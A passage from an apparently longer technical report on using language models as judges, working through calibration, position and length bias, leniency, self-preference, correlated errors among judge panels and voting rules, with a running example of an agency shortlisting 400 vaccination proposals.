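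The last format uses the numbers behind a model's words. Before a model produces a word, it gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show a model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the difference between the logits for "True" and "False":

z = ℓ_True − ℓ_False

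p_raw = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If the logits are 3 and 1, z is 2 and the raw probability is 0.88. Raw probabilities like this are often wrong. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) found that the average gap between stated probability and actual success on exam questions was about 0.2 for raw probabilities and between 0.02 and 0.04 for models trained on records of past right and wrong answers.

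A correction that takes less work replaces z with αz + β and fits α and β to labelled examples. Terven and colleagues used 500. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.6, the 0.88 becomes 0.60. The candidates stay in the same order as long as α is positive, but the agency can use the corrected scores to estimate how many candidates above a cutoff are good. The correction may not carry over to new questions. Terven and colleagues fitted theirs on one set of trivia questions, and on a second set even their best system for deciding which answers to release scored worse than releasing none.

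This format suits questions with a definite answer. A proposal isn't true or false, so the agency would have to ask whether a specialist would approve it. The agency would also need a model whose provider reveals the logits. Most providers don't, which is why Norman and colleagues couldn't test calibration in their study of 21 judges.

### Order of presentation

Many judges favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. Among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, the small Qwen model leaned most, 19 percentage points from an even split between the two positions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned least, at 0.2 points. The typical judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and 17% from a harder set, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on the harder set. All the models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, so the figures may not hold with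 it on.

A judge's preference for the first or second answer on one task poorly predicts its preference on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4 points in that study. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries in both orders, it chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on only one pair. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used a model to compare statements for political science studies, and the model favored the second statement in one study but had almost no preference for either position in another.

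*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that order effects are strongest between near-equal candidates. *JEV versus LLMs* found that nearly 9% of verdicts changed with the order, yet the scales built from the two orders correlated at 0.98. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* were much less stable, failing the swap test on 31% of comparisons on average. Part of the difference may be that the *LLMAdBench* answers were harder to tell apart. For the agency, the order would rarely move a bad proposal to the top, but it could easily decide which proposal takes the last place on the shortlist.

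Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the judge's bias toward one position. If the judge gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%. When the judge only picks a winner, a pair whose winner changes with the order counts as half a win for each proposal. Judging both orders doubles the number of judgments, and it can't show which proposal is better if the judge can't distinguish them. Prompts such as the one in *TrustJudge* also tell the judge to ignore the order. The instruction itself adds no judgments, but checking whether it worked requires judging pairs in both orders.

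### Length and polish

Evidence conflicts on whether model judges favor longer answers. For all 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study, the correlation between how much longer an answer was and whether it won was below 0.011, practically zero. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. In simulated consultations with patients, the gain was up to three places.

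Neither figure shows how much of the effect is bias, because longer medical answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria. An experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, described by Ansari and colleagues, gives stronger evidence of bias. Long answers still scored well after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges, but not in the fourth, Skywork.

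Training models to please people may make their mistakes more persuasive and so harder to detect. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) followed a small model through its training and had three other models judge its answers to school maths problems. Some wrong answers fooled the judges when shown without working. When the judges could read the working, they caught 72% of these answers from the model before it was trained on preferences, but only 60% afterwards.

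To test for a length bias, the agency can have a model pad 20 proposals to twice their length without adding anything, then see whether the scores rise. If they do, the simplest fix is to make the generator write every proposal to the same template and word limit. For candidates that already exist, an analyst can add terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = (b_i − b_j) + γ(length_i − length_j) + δ(order)

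Here b is the logarithm of a candidate's strength, and the order term is +1 if *i* comes first and −1 if it comes second. The fitted values of b estimate how the candidates would compare at equal length and with no advantage from position. However, adjusting for length also removes any credit that longer proposals deserve for saying more.

According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google recommends having a separate evaluator score each criterion so that good formatting doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. Separate scoring can't help when polish makes the claim itself look accurate, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

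### Leniency

The agency's judge wrongly passes more proposals than it wrongly rejects, and many judges are lenient in the same way. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), models graded students' maths solutions and gave too many points to work that looked plausible or reached the right answer. In two of the published examples, the judge identified the student's key error but deducted fewer points than an expert would.

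*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized models passed between 78% and 99% of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. But the prompt asked whether the answer followed, not whether every step was there, and a reader can often infer a missing step. A stricter instruction might have changed the result considerably.

Some judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers to legal questions with the official answer. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, mostly ones that were correct but vague, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) gave a judge and a human the same annotation guide, and the judge chose the more severe label in 65% of their disagreements. A judge may be stricter when it has an explicit standard to apply, though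 the maths graders had a rubric and were still lenient.

*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* found that a high leaderboard rating doesn't predict how well a model catches bad answers, so a model's general reputation is little help in choosing a strict judge. The agency should measure the two error rates separately and include some proposals that it knows are bad, such as ones that use education alone. If the judge identifies the flaws but still passes the proposals, the staff can raise the threshold, write a new rubric, or make certain items mandatory so that failing any one of them means rejection.

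### Preference for a model's own output

A strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right. To find out how much of the preference is deserved, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday questions in three steps:

1. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.
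2. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own both times.
3. The model then compared pairs of equally good answers that other models had written. The researchers picked one answer in each pair as the target and recorded how often the model chose it both times.

The bias is the rate from step 2 minus the rate from step 3. LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased model, chose its own answer 74% of the time and the target 43% of the time, a bias of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.23, so it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to zero. Seven of the 20 were poor judges even when one answer was clearly better, so their bias figures are unreliable.

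Step 3 doesn't seem to remove the effect of a general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it also does this. Every pair in that step counts twice, once with each answer as the target, so the rate is half the share of pairs on which the model chooses the same answer in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for a judge whose choice changes with the order. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes in them would still appear to favour its own answers. The measure also depends on the two scoring models, although three human experts agreed with about 80% of the models' decisions on which answers were equal, in a sample chosen to be difficult.

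Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. They took the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This method has a different weakness, because a model that is better at medicine than the others might be correct to rank its own answer higher. Physicians are still reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known which judges' rankings are closer to theirs.

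The judges in the medical study favoured their own family's answers without knowing who had written them, so name recognition does not explain the preference. When the researchers revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric made almost no difference. The cause is more likely a shared style or a shared idea of a good answer, which would also explain why the two models from each company showed a similar amount of bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports the same tendency within the Qwen family when models judge image-and-text answers.

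The bias may shrink when there is a definite standard. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) examined how models judge proofs that computer programs are correct. GPT-5.2 accepted no wrong proofs from any model family, including its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were stricter with proofs from their own families.

One remedy for self-preference is to make the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then pick the one that wins on most of them. Yang and colleagues tried this on four highly biased models and reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the gain came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%, while the other three improved by less than a fifth on average. Using a judge from a different company than the generator, or combining judges from several companies, is safer. If one model wrote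 all 400 of the agency's proposals, self-preference would mainly raise the pass rate and leave the ranking much the same. It becomes a serious problem once the list also includes proposals from staff or other models.

### Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

Sun and colleagues found across several models that those better at solving problems are, on average, better at judging answers to them. But even on problems a model could solve, it chose the worse of two answers 15% to 35% of the time. Giving the models the correct answer raised the judging accuracy of all of them to about 95%.

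Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the link into a formula. They assume that a judge without an answer key works out its own answer and approves a candidate that matches it. Let c be the chance that the judge's own answer is right and k the number of possible answers. The chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (the AUC, with ties counting half) is then

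AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

On four-option questions, a judge that is right 70% of the time has an AUC of 0.80, while one that guesses is right 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.50. In tests, judges did no better than guessing on research mathematics but were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science.

The formula also assumes that the judge and the generator make unrelated mistakes. If ρ is the chance that a wrong candidate matches the judge's own answer, the AUC becomes (1 + c − ρ)/2. For the 70% judge, ρ is 0.10 when its errors are spread evenly. If it always makes the same mistake as the generator, ρ is 0.30 and the AUC drops from 0.80 to 0.70. This fits the finding in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) that models gain little from checking their own solutions and more from having a different family check them. Models don't seem to be especially good at predicting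 their own errors, which could have offset this. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam answers were right, Qwen, which was better at the exam, predicted more accurately than Llama on both models' answers.

Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with one right answer and a judge that has no rubric or outside evidence. Checking can be much easier than solving when a rubric supplies the standard or a small test is enough. The agency's judge can detect that a budget doesn't add up without being able to design a good vaccination programme. But it also needs the information that the evidence for education alone is weak. The staff can put the expert panel's findings in its prompt, which is the closest they can come to giving it the correct answer.

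### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning helps a judge most when the candidate answer doesn't show its working. Zhu and colleagues asked three models whether answers to competition maths problems were correct. When the models saw only the final answer, they were right 55% of the time if they replied immediately and 85% if they had a short scratchpad to reason in. The scratchpad also raised their agreement with 19 students from a kappa of 0.07 to 0.48. When the models saw the working too, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 85% to 91%, but kappa stayed at about 0.5.

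The jump from 55% to 85% overstates the benefit. The researchers chose the 40 test items so that an immediate reply had been wrong on about half of them, which left a lot of room for improvement.

More reasoning doesn't reliably remove bias. In Yang and colleagues' tests, asking a model to explain before judging didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it slightly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that training a model to reason can strengthen its preference for solutions that resemble its own.

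How a judge uses the extra words seems to matter more than how many it writes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined written verdicts on puzzles and programming problems. Successful judges did their own work, such as rederiving a puzzle's rule from the examples. In one part of the study, 85% to 100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer had accepted the answer's framing and checked the answer against that framing instead of the problem.

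Judges can be trained to solve a problem themselves before judging an answer. Sun and colleagues rewarded a small model for doing this as well as for reaching the right verdict, and its average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. The agency could try something similar by prompting the judge to list what usually makes a vaccination measure fail before it reads the proposal. But a judge's own work can also mislead it. In the debate study, some judges derived a slightly wrong rule and then reasoned their way to rejecting a correct answer.

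## Choosing among candidates with imperfect judges

The agency can fund only a few of its 400 proposals, so the staff eventually have to act on the judge's verdicts. Suppose "good" now means good enough to fund, a stricter standard than "worth a closer look", and 80 of the proposals (20%) meet it. If the judge passes 90% of these and 20% of the other 320, it passes 72 good proposals and 64 bad ones, so only 53% of the proposals it passes are good.

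### The generation-verification gap

The agency's list certainly contains a good proposal, but if the staff pick one of the 136 passed proposals at random, they get a good one only 53% of the time. This difference of 47 percentage points is the generation-verification gap. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap as coverage, which is how often the candidates include a good answer, minus how often the selection method picks one.

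Confusingly, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, use the same name for the improvement that a verifier brings:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the verifier and J is the average quality of the answers. The function w turns the verifier's score û_g into a weight, which for a pass/fail verifier is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the paper's example, three of five answers to an arithmetic problem about babysitting wages are right, or 60%. The verifier passes two right answers and a wrong one that adds an invented $2 bonus, so 66.7% of the answers it passes are right, a gap of 6.7 points.

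The agency's judge raises the share of good proposals from 20% to 53%, a gap of 33 points as Song and colleagues define it. A better judge would increase this gap and reduce the 47-point shortfall, so a reader who confuses the two definitions will draw the wrong conclusion. "Gain from filtering" is a clearer name for what Song and colleagues measure.

They also define a relative gain, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. The agency's relative gain is 33 out of a possible 80 points, or 41%. Song and colleagues measured relative gain by having models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families check their own answers to maths problems, with 128 answers per problem. When the model explained its verdict and gave a score, the relative gain rose steadily with the amount of computing used to pre-train the model. They conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm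 of that computing. The absolute gain showed no such trend, and the smallest models gained nothing from checking themselves.

On school maths problems, judging helped most when the judge was much stronger than the generator. A Qwen-2 judge with 72 billion parameters raised the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter model's answers by 25 points, but its own by only 2. When the small model judged the large one's answers, their accuracy fell by 4 points. A stronger generator makes subtler mistakes, so an agency that upgrades its generator should consider upgrading the judge too.

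These models are old, but the exceptions are still instructive. On trivia questions, the gain was below one point at every model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, only the largest models improved, but they improved a lot. One went from 9% to 26%. Judging a vaccination proposal is partly like answering trivia, because it depends on knowing which measures have worked.

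### What a pass is worth

Let g be the share of candidates that are good, a the chance that the judge passes a good one, and b the chance that it passes a bad one. Bayes' rule gives the share of passed candidates that are good:

share good = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. If the agency generates 4,000 proposals instead of 400, the judge will pass about 1,360, and 53% of them will still be good. Generating more proposals helps when the list may not yet contain a good one, but it doesn't make a proposal that passes more likely to be good.

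The rarity of good candidates matters far more. If only 1% of the 400 are good, the judge passes about 4 good proposals and 79 bad ones, so the share of passed proposals that are good falls to about 4%, even though the judge is as accurate as before. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and proves that the share of wrong answers among the passes always rises as correct ones get rarer. So an agency can't assume that a judge's record on an easy problem will hold on a hard one.

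Across several questions, more sampling can make the results worse. Suppose 20% of candidates are good on one of the agency's problems and 1% are good on another. If the agency draws one candidate for each, the judge will pass the first 34% of the time and the second 21% of the time, and about 35% of passed candidates will be good. If it keeps drawing until a candidate passes on each problem, only 29% of passed candidates will be good, because the hard problem now always gets an answer, which is nearly always bad. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks, where tests written by people served as the verifier. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and further attempts on the hard ones increasingly produced programs that passed the tests but were wrong.

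One option is to use a judge that gives graded scores, so the staff can raise the threshold as the pool grows. This works only if the highest scores go mostly to good proposals. If the judge gives its top marks to polished information campaigns, a bigger pool supplies more of them. Song and colleagues saw something similar when a judge compared answers in knockout tournaments. The gain generally shrank from one round to the next, and they suggest that more and more of the surviving answers had benefited from the judge's errors.

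Choosing the most common answer requires no judge, but it fails when the model rarely gives the right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found many problems where the model reached the right answer, but too rarely for it to win a vote. Likewise, the proposal the model gives the agency most often may not be the best one.

### Validators on unsolved questions

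Questions that nobody has answered are a severe test of selection, because good candidates are rare and there is no answer key. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They cover mathematics, physics, programming, history and science fiction, among other subjects. Models answered them, and another model checked each answer in three stages:

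1. It worked out what question the answer seemed to address and compared that with the real one.
2. It looked for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judged whether the answer was correct and complete.

The validator repeated its checks, and an answer had to pass every stage. Nie and colleagues then asked experts, including some of the people who posted the questions, to check the answers that passed.

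| Model | Answers passed | Answers checked by people | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Distinct questions** | **144** | **91** | **10** |

For 144 questions, at least one answer passed the validator. People checked answers to 91 of these questions and found a correct one for only 10, or 11%. This figure probably understates how well the validator performs, because wrong answers are easier to confirm than correct ones and so are overrepresented among the checked answers. If every unchecked question had a correct answer, the figure would be 44%.

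Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The validator couldn't search the web, so running it more times would not have helped. A program that looked up each reference might have caught many of these answers.

Before using the validators on unsolved questions, Nie and colleagues tried them on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. The published rates imply that 65 of the 500 answers (13%) were correct. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 whether each answer was correct, 13% of the answers it passed were right, so its approval carried almost no information. The most precise method required two models to approve unanimously after the full set of checks. It passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected the other 49 correct ones.

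Nie and colleagues justify the approach partly by their finding that models are better at validating answers than producing them. Their strongest model, o3, answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of the answers were wrong and a validator that rejected all of them would have been right more than 65% of the time. A more useful measure is the share of passed answers that are correct, which was 40% for the best validator.

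These models are well behind those of late 2026, which would surely solve and validate more of the questions. The arithmetic still applies wherever good answers are rare.

### Requiring several approvals

One remedy is to require approval from more than one judge. If three judges make independent errors, all three will pass a good proposal with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and a bad one with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. About 58 good proposals and 3 bad ones then survive, so about 96% of the survivors are good, compared with 53% with a single judge. However, three judges reject 22 good proposals, while a single judge rejects 8.

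Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, study the general rule, in which at least k of n checkers must approve. If no answer gets enough approvals, the generator tries again. A candidate that each checker approves with probability a passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ from i = k to n of C(n, i) · aⁱ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. With the agency's figures and independent errors, the rule gives these results:

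| Rule | Good proposals passed (of 80) | Bad proposals passed (of 320) | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 72 | 64 | 53% |
| 2 of 3 | 78 | 33 | 70% |
| 3 of 3 | 58 | 3 | 96% |
| 4 of 5 | 73 | 2 | 97% |

Requiring four approvals out of five works better on both counts than requiring three out of three, because one mistaken rejection no longer rules out a good proposal. It requires two more judgements per proposal.

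Watts and Sokol tested the rule on a single algebra problem. GPT-4o-mini usually solved it, but after the user insisted on a wrong answer, it gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 runs. Checkers running on the same model approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. When an answer needed four approvals out of six to be released, 15.6% of the released answers were wrong, close to the 15.5% and 17.2% that their two formulas predicted. Each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In a second test, a customer-service bot revealed a password in 22% of its replies without checking and 3.2% with it.

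The two predictions treat shared errors differently. The simpler formula gives every wrong answer the same chance of approval, while the other gives each answer its own. Suppose the agency's judge has a 20% pass rate for bad proposals because it passes 64 of them on every run and rejects the other 256 on every run. Fifty runs will then pass the same 64. If the judge is just as consistent about good proposals, the share of good ones among approved proposals stays at 53% no matter how many approvals the staff require. The same is true of three different judges that make identical errors.

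Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as cost rises, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is a good one. As n and k grow together in the right proportion, the system releases almost nothing except this most-approved output. If that output is bad, such as an eloquent information campaign, extra checking makes matters worse. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that the most-approved output is good when the set of possible answers is huge. Their projection of one failure in a trillion, at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer to the algebra problem, therefore deserves little weight. It rests on a sample of no more than 100 answers, which could easily miss a rare wrong answer that every checker approves.

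### How much judges' errors overlap

Using different models instead of repeated runs should make errors more independent, but the evidence suggests that it often helps less than one would hope. Analysts usually measure the overlap by the correlation ρ between judges' errors, averaged over pairs of judges. They convert it to an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges count as ten when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. This effective number of judges describes how much averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right.

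In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel scored 72.0% overall and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel.

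Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. If nine models read a sentence more literally than most people do, all nine would count as wrong. The distinction hardly matters to the agency, which wants to know what its specialists would say.

Stronger judges make fewer errors, but those errors can overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Choosing judges from different companies is a sensible precaution against self-preference, but it did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different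 companies and 0.40 between different Gemini models.

Mislabelled pairs may explain part of the 0.56 correlation. If people recorded the wrong preference for a few pairs, three excellent judges will all appear to get those pairs wrong, and judges that are right 92% of the time make few other errors to dilute the effect. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for their weaker judges, but those judges made far more errors of their own.

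A correlation of 0.56 could arise if the agency's three judges shared one verdict on 56% of the proposals and judged the rest independently. Requiring three approvals instead of one would then raise the share of good proposals on the shortlist from 53% to 64%, well short of the 96% expected from fully independent judges.

Adding weaker judges can bring in more independent evidence. Errors by frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The agency would need labels to know which panel is more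 accurate on its own question.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of proposals from two generators, they produce 1,000 votes but at most 100 independent observations. Treating every vote as independent can make a chance difference look significant. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, this happened in 28% of repeated samples, although it was rare for maths questions.

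### Weaver: weighting judges without labels

Better judges should count for more. In the agency's example, a pass from the judge multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A weaker judge that passes 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones multiplies them by only 1.5. Setting such weights normally takes many expert labels. Weaver, a system built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, estimates the weights mostly from how often the judges agree.

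Two judges can reveal their accuracy without an answer key. Suppose each passes 34% of the agency's proposals. If their verdicts had nothing to do with quality, or with each other, both would pass the same proposal 0.34², or 11.6%, of the time. Suppose they actually both pass 19.4%. If their errors are independent, the extra 7.8 points must come from both judges responding to quality. For two equally accurate judges,

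extra agreement = g(1 − g)(a − b)²

When g is 0.2, a − b is 0.7. Combined with the overall pass rate of 34%, this gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, which are the judge's true figures. With three or more judges of different accuracy, each pair of judges gives another equation, and a program finds the values that best fit all the equations.

Weaver applies this idea to a collection of 33 reward models and judges:

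1. It puts their scores on a common scale, converts them to pass or fail, and drops the judges that seem least reliable.
2. It estimates the share of good answers from a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions.
3. It estimates each judge's pass rates for good and bad answers from the pattern of agreement.
4. It combines the verdicts by Bayes' rule and picks the answer most likely to be good.

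Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on maths, science and general-knowledge questions, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and the majority answer was right 72.2% of the time. Weaver reached 87.7%, only 4.2 points below the 91.9% that a perfect verifier would reach. This generation-verification gap was 9 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

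Running 33 judges on every answer takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model of 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score from the question and the answer. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by 99.97%. The agency could do the same if it screened proposals every week, but this would hardly be worthwhile for a single list of 400.

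These results are strong, but the method assumes that judges' errors are independent once one knows whether an answer is good. When they aren't, Weaver counts agreement caused by shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the agency's two judges share one verdict on a fifth of the proposals. They then agree more often, and the same calculation gives pass rates of nearly 100% for good proposals and 18% for bad ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding judges brought smaller and smaller gains, which they attributed to shared biases on hard questions. They also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they sorted the questions by how many of the answers were correct, which an agency couldn't do without an answer key.

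In Kohli's study, weighting the nine judges by accuracy, or using the older Dawid–Skene method, which also infers accuracy from agreement, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. This seems to contradict Weaver's results, but the difference is probably due to the judges. Kohli's were about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain from favouring one over another. The success rates of Weaver's judges differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting can keep poor judges from outvoting good ones, but it doesn't help when all the judges lack the knowledge needed.

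### Agreement with one another and with people

On open-ended questions, model judges can agree with one another because they share a standard that people don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, covering health, finance and everyday life. It used two subjective criteria and one that a rater could check against the task's stated constraints. The figures are average correlations between pairs.

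| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's constraints | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human baseline, compared with 88% on the checkable criterion. The judges' agreement with one another doesn't show how far they were from the human raters.

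Mukherjee and colleagues convert the correlations into angles between sets of scores, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. They conclude from a projection that no number of these judges, averaged together, would match a single person on the subjective criteria. The remaining gap is small, though. For acceptable language, the angle from the average of two human raters is 75.4 degrees for one judge, 67.6 for five judges averaged together, and 64.4 for a third person. The projected limit for adding more judges is 66.5. Averaging five judges therefore raises the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.38, which closes much of the gap to the person's 0.43. A panel of several people would do better than one person, so the judges would fall further short of a panel.

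The gap was wider on a separate set of community-health questions, where judges choosing the better of two answers had a kappa of 0.45 with one another and 0.13 with people. This result is concerning because the questions are close to the agency's own subject, although the dataset doesn't show how well the people agreed among themselves.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether clarifying a rubric where judges disagree fixes such problems. The study used five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, from three companies. Han and Kim split each rubric into clauses and found the ones that divided the judges most. A model then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

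On SummEval, a set of expert-rated news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting the control clauses produced no such rise, so targeting the disputed ones clearly increased consensus. Agreement with the experts didn't detectably change (estimated difference −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). If anything, the judges matched the experts slightly better after the control edits. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. The medical test was weak because they had edited only 5 of its 34 criteria.

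A vaccination rubric could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it asks whether "evidence supports the promised effect". Some judges accept any published study, while others expect a systematic review. A model asked to remove the ambiguity might rewrite the clause as "cites at least one published study". The judges would then agree with each other, but the specialists would be no happier with the results, because they meant a systematic review. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

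### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among judges is evidence that a proposal is good only to the extent that they rarely agree on a bad one. The quantity to estimate is

P(all approve | good) / P(all approve | bad)

which multiplies the odds that the proposal is good. For three of the agency's judges, it is about 91 if their errors are independent and 4.5 if their errors are identical, the same as for one judge. With the correlation of 0.56, it is about 7.

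The agency can estimate this ratio by having specialists label a random sample of 100 proposals, of which about 80 will be bad. If the three judges' errors are independent, all three should approve about one of those 80. They will all approve about nine if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, and about 16 if their errors are identical. A hundred labels are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but they can show whether a second and third judge are worth paying for. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) applies a similar idea to planning. It uses a pilot to estimate how correlated the verifiers' errors are, then uses that estimate to decide how to divide a budget between generating more candidates and checking them.

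A complicated voting rule is probably unnecessary. Hossain and colleagues built a program that used a small trusted set to choose among majority voting and three alternatives. On eight new sets of factual questions, it chose majority voting every time.

The staff can also give the judges different tasks, so that they are less likely to make the same errors. One could check the budget, another could compare the proposal with the expert panel's findings, and a program could look up the references. Agreement among these checks would be stronger evidence than agreement among three general verdicts on the same text. Song and colleagues found some support for this even within a single model. When they asked it to check answers in different ways, the scores were only weakly correlated, and keeping the answers that passed every check usually improved accuracy.

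When good proposals are rare, a judge's rejections are more reliable than its approvals. The agency's single judge rejects 264 proposals, of which only eight (3%) are good, while barely half of the 136 it approves are good. Specialists could set the rejected proposals aside and read only the approved ones. Whether this is safe also depends on the judge. In Nie and colleagues' exam test, the strict two-model validator rejected 460 answers, and about 11% of them were correct, only slightly below the 13% in the whole set. Specialists should read a random sample of the rejected proposals before the agency discards them.

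## Collecting expert judgements to calibrate against

The agency has so far used its specialists' marks on 100 proposals as the standard for its judge, so a judge adjusted to match those marks will also repeat the specialists' mistakes. Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent while the staff are collecting the marks but very hard to remove afterwards.

### Choosing the experts

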